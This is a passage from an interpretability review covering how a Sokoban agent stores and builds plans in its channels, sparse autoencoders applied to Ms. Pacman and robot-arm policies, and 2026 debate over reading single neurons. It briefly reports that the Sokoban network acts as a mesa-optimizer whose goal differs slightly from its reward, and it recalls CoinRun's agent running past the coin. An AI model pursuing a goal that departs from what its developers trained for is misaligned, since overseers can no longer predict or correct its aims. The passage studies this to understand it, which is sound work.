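Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes each box onto a target in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned to play through reinforcement learning, and nobody programmed it to search for solutions. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next.

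The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many of them stored future moves. If the player is going to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the box's route and a "right" channel is active on the next two. Anyone who knows what each channel represents can read the plan from these activations. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later move until the earlier one is over, and the move then passes to a short-term channel.

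Because the plan sits in individual channels, the researchers could look at the weights between those channels to see how the network builds it:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the player activate the path channels on nearby squares.
2. Other filters lengthen these fragments a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so the network prefers to turn only when it can't continue.
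3. Obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The filters that lengthen a path also carry the negative values back along it, which erases a dead end and lets another route take over.
4. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

A made-up rule shows how the last step can turn a small lead into a decision. Suppose each direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus the other direction's old value, with negative results set to zero. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they become 0.40 and 0.15 after one round, and 0.45 and 0 after two. When the researchers gave the real network a level with two equally good routes, only one was still active within a couple of steps. When they removed the weights that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

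Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs these channels to remember its plan. They erased what a channel had stored from the previous step but let it respond normally to the current image, which isolates the role of memory better than deleting the channel outright. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

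They then changed activations to rewrite the plan and see whether the agent would take a different action. Edits to the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time. Edits to the channels for the player's own movements succeeded only 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels don't matter while the player is pushing a box. Earlier researchers had used probes to read the same plans, and edits based on those probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player. The probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The correlation between the coin and the wall in CoinRun can mislead in the same way.

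One edit made the Sokoban agent more capable, something Hilton's team had left as an open question for CoinRun. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied its path-lengthening weights by 1.4, it could sustain longer plans and solved a 40 by 40 level. The result comes from one level, but the idea for the edit came directly from knowing what the weights do.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal. They have strong evidence for the search but more limited evidence about the goal. They did find a small mismatch between the goal and the reward. The agent lost 0.1 reward for every step in training, so it should prefer short routes, but its path activations don't encode a route's length. The agent still usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to its target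 sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. They regard the mismatch as harmless, and it is much milder than running past the coin.

The researchers mostly closed the gap for this Sokoban network. They couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, but they found the same path-building filters and the same competition between directions in four other networks trained from different starting points. Sokoban is easier than CoinRun in one respect, because the board stays still and every square has its own activation. In CoinRun the picture scrolls with the character, so a plan tied to positions on the screen would have to shift at every step.

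The published CoinRun agent can't store a plan, but each action changes the next image and so affects what the agent does later. Ordinary attribution can't trace these effects because gradients don't pass through the game program. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, proposes training a second network to imitate CoinRun so that gradients could flow back through several steps of play. The draft describes an edit that made an agent jump onto buzzsaws as if they were boxes, but the statistics are missing, so attribution across several steps remains an open problem for CoinRun.

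### Can other methods find features that NMF missed?

NMF summarised the 32 channels of layer 2b with 16 patterns. That works if the layer has only a few important features and each mostly has its own channel. But a network might represent more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels. Researchers call this superposition, and it would make individual channels appear to respond to unrelated things. The hard-to-read features in CoinRun's later layers could be an example of superposition.

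A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo such mixing. It takes the activations of one layer, h, converts them into a longer list of feature strengths, z, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b so that the rebuilt activations ĥ are as close as possible to h. Each column of W_dec is then one feature's pattern, which plays the same role as a row of H in NMF.

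The main difference is that NMF limits the total number of patterns, while a sparse autoencoder allows only a few to be active at once. In CoinRun, NMF had fewer patterns than the layer had channels, and all of them could be active together. A sparse autoencoder usually has more patterns than the layer has units. Its patterns can also contain negative numbers, so a feature can lower some activations while raising others.

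In an imaginary layer with two channels, a coin gives (1, 0), a buzzsaw gives (0, 1) and a box gives (1, 1). NMF with two patterns rebuilds all three perfectly, but it represents the box as a coin plus a buzzsaw. A sparse autoencoder that allows only one active feature can't combine patterns, so it has to learn a separate one for the box. This is an improvement as long as objects rarely overlap. If a coin and a buzzsaw appeared at the same position, the autoencoder would represent them as a box.

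DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* applied a sparse autoencoder to a DQN agent that plays Ms. Pacman. The autoencoder expanded the 512 units of the agent's last hidden layer into 2,048 features, with 50 active at a time. About 80% of the features never fired in 1,000 test games, which left roughly 400 in use.

One feature fired on about 1% of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the maze. It pushed the agent towards continuing left or turning up, and away from turning back. The agent's outputs are a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so each unit of a feature's strength raises or lowers each action's score by a fixed amount. A feature's effect on the agent's choices can therefore be calculated exactly, without choosing a baseline or path as integrated gradients requires.

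Another feature fired on 2.4% of frames, while the player was losing its last life. DuPlessie argues that the agent gained nothing from learning to recognise this moment, because the game ignores the joystick then. I don't think that follows, because a DQN agent learns to forecast future reward for each action, and the forecast should drop to zero when the game is about to end. Recognising the last death makes the forecast more accurate without improving any action, as recognising the coin can in CoinRun.

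Neither feature is simply an object on the screen, and both describe the kind of situation that Hilton's team had trouble finding in their agent's later layers. But DuPlessie picked them by hand and doesn't report how many of the other features made sense. It would be easy to try the same thing on CoinRun, whose second dense layer also has 512 units and feeds straight into the outputs. If a feature there has the pattern d and the strength z, it changes the preference for moving right over moving left by

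z × d·(w_right − w_left)

where w_right and w_left are the weights that lead to those two action scores. A feature that responded to coins and had a result near zero would have been a clear hint that coins don't steer the agent.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) also applied the method to two models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Example patches are less helpful here because a feature may respond to a stage of a movement rather than to anything visible. The researchers therefore found the turning points in the arm's path, grouped them into recurring events such as grasping and releasing, and ranked features by how sharply their activation changed at those events.

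Before using the features, the researchers checked whether the autoencoder had captured what the robot needs by replacing a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones and letting the robot carry on. In a model called OpenVLA, the rebuilt activations at one layer accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the originals, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Even at the best layer tested, the success rate was only 35%. The other model, π0.5, still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer. A close numerical match can evidently leave out something essential. The same test would be worth running on NMF, by replacing layer 2b's activations with the sum of its 16 patterns and counting how often the CoinRun agent dies.

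To avoid this damage in their main experiments, Jin and colleagues changed only the feature they were interested in:

h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of the chosen feature, dᵢ is its pattern, and α is the factor by which they scale it. An α of 0 removes the feature, and anything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in h. They removed one feature at a time and averaged the results over the top few in each ranking:

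| Part of the model | Normal success | Top features by event | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action part, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, ranking features by event worked much better than picking the most active ones, whose removal lowered success by only about 4 points. In π0.5, the result depended almost entirely on which part of the model the researchers edited. Single edits to the vision and language part had very little effect, while single edits to the part that produces movements usually stopped the robot from succeeding at all.

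These effects are large but not specific. When the researchers removed features chosen for one task, success on other tasks fell by nearly as much. In CoinRun, removing the buzzsaw feature raised deaths from buzzsaws without changing deaths from other causes. Part of this difference comes from the measurements, because Hilton's team recorded what killed the character, while a success rate doesn't show what went wrong.

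Jin's team got more informative results when they measured the movement itself. In each of two bowl-lifting tasks, they scaled one feature to 1.5 times its normal strength, and the robot lifted the bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher and still completed every trial. One of the two features came from the random group, so the ranking misses some useful features. On a real robot, suppressing selected features kept the arm further from the coloured chips it was instructed to approach, but the researchers couldn't reliably control which colour it went to.

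Sparse autoencoders can find features in layers that no longer mainly represent objects, and researchers can test those features by editing them. The features may still be incomplete or hard to name, and the later layers of the CoinRun agent are no better understood than when Hilton's team studied them.

### Are single channels the right thing to study?

Most of the patterns that NMF found in layer 2b were close to single channels. Cammarata, a coauthor of the CoinRun study, now thinks something similar holds for much larger networks. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published as a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic report that a neuron contributed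 two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

They reached that figure by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it adds the word "John" to the output. CoinRun's coin feature, which responds to both coins and speed, may be a real exception.

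In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features do. If these results hold up, sparse autoencoders may be less necessary than they seemed.

Hilton's team blamed CoinRun's unreadable later layers on a lack of variety in the game, but Cammarata's essay offers another explanation. He and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Hilton's team used for comparison. After changes to the architecture, with the same training images and network size, he found that 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This suggests that a network's design can make its later layers hard to interpret even when its training data are varied.

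Hilton is unconvinced by the essay's optimism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The two positions are closer than they look, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only the start of an explanation. The CoinRun agent's coin channel was fairly easy to label, but the label didn't reveal that the agent would run past the coin.

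The number of neurons is also a problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active neurons at each step and found that a language model could work with a small share of its neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Layer 2b has only 32 channels, so a person can look at them all. The 2026 work has narrowed the question of which units to study, at least for language models, but how thousands of readable units work together is still an open problem.
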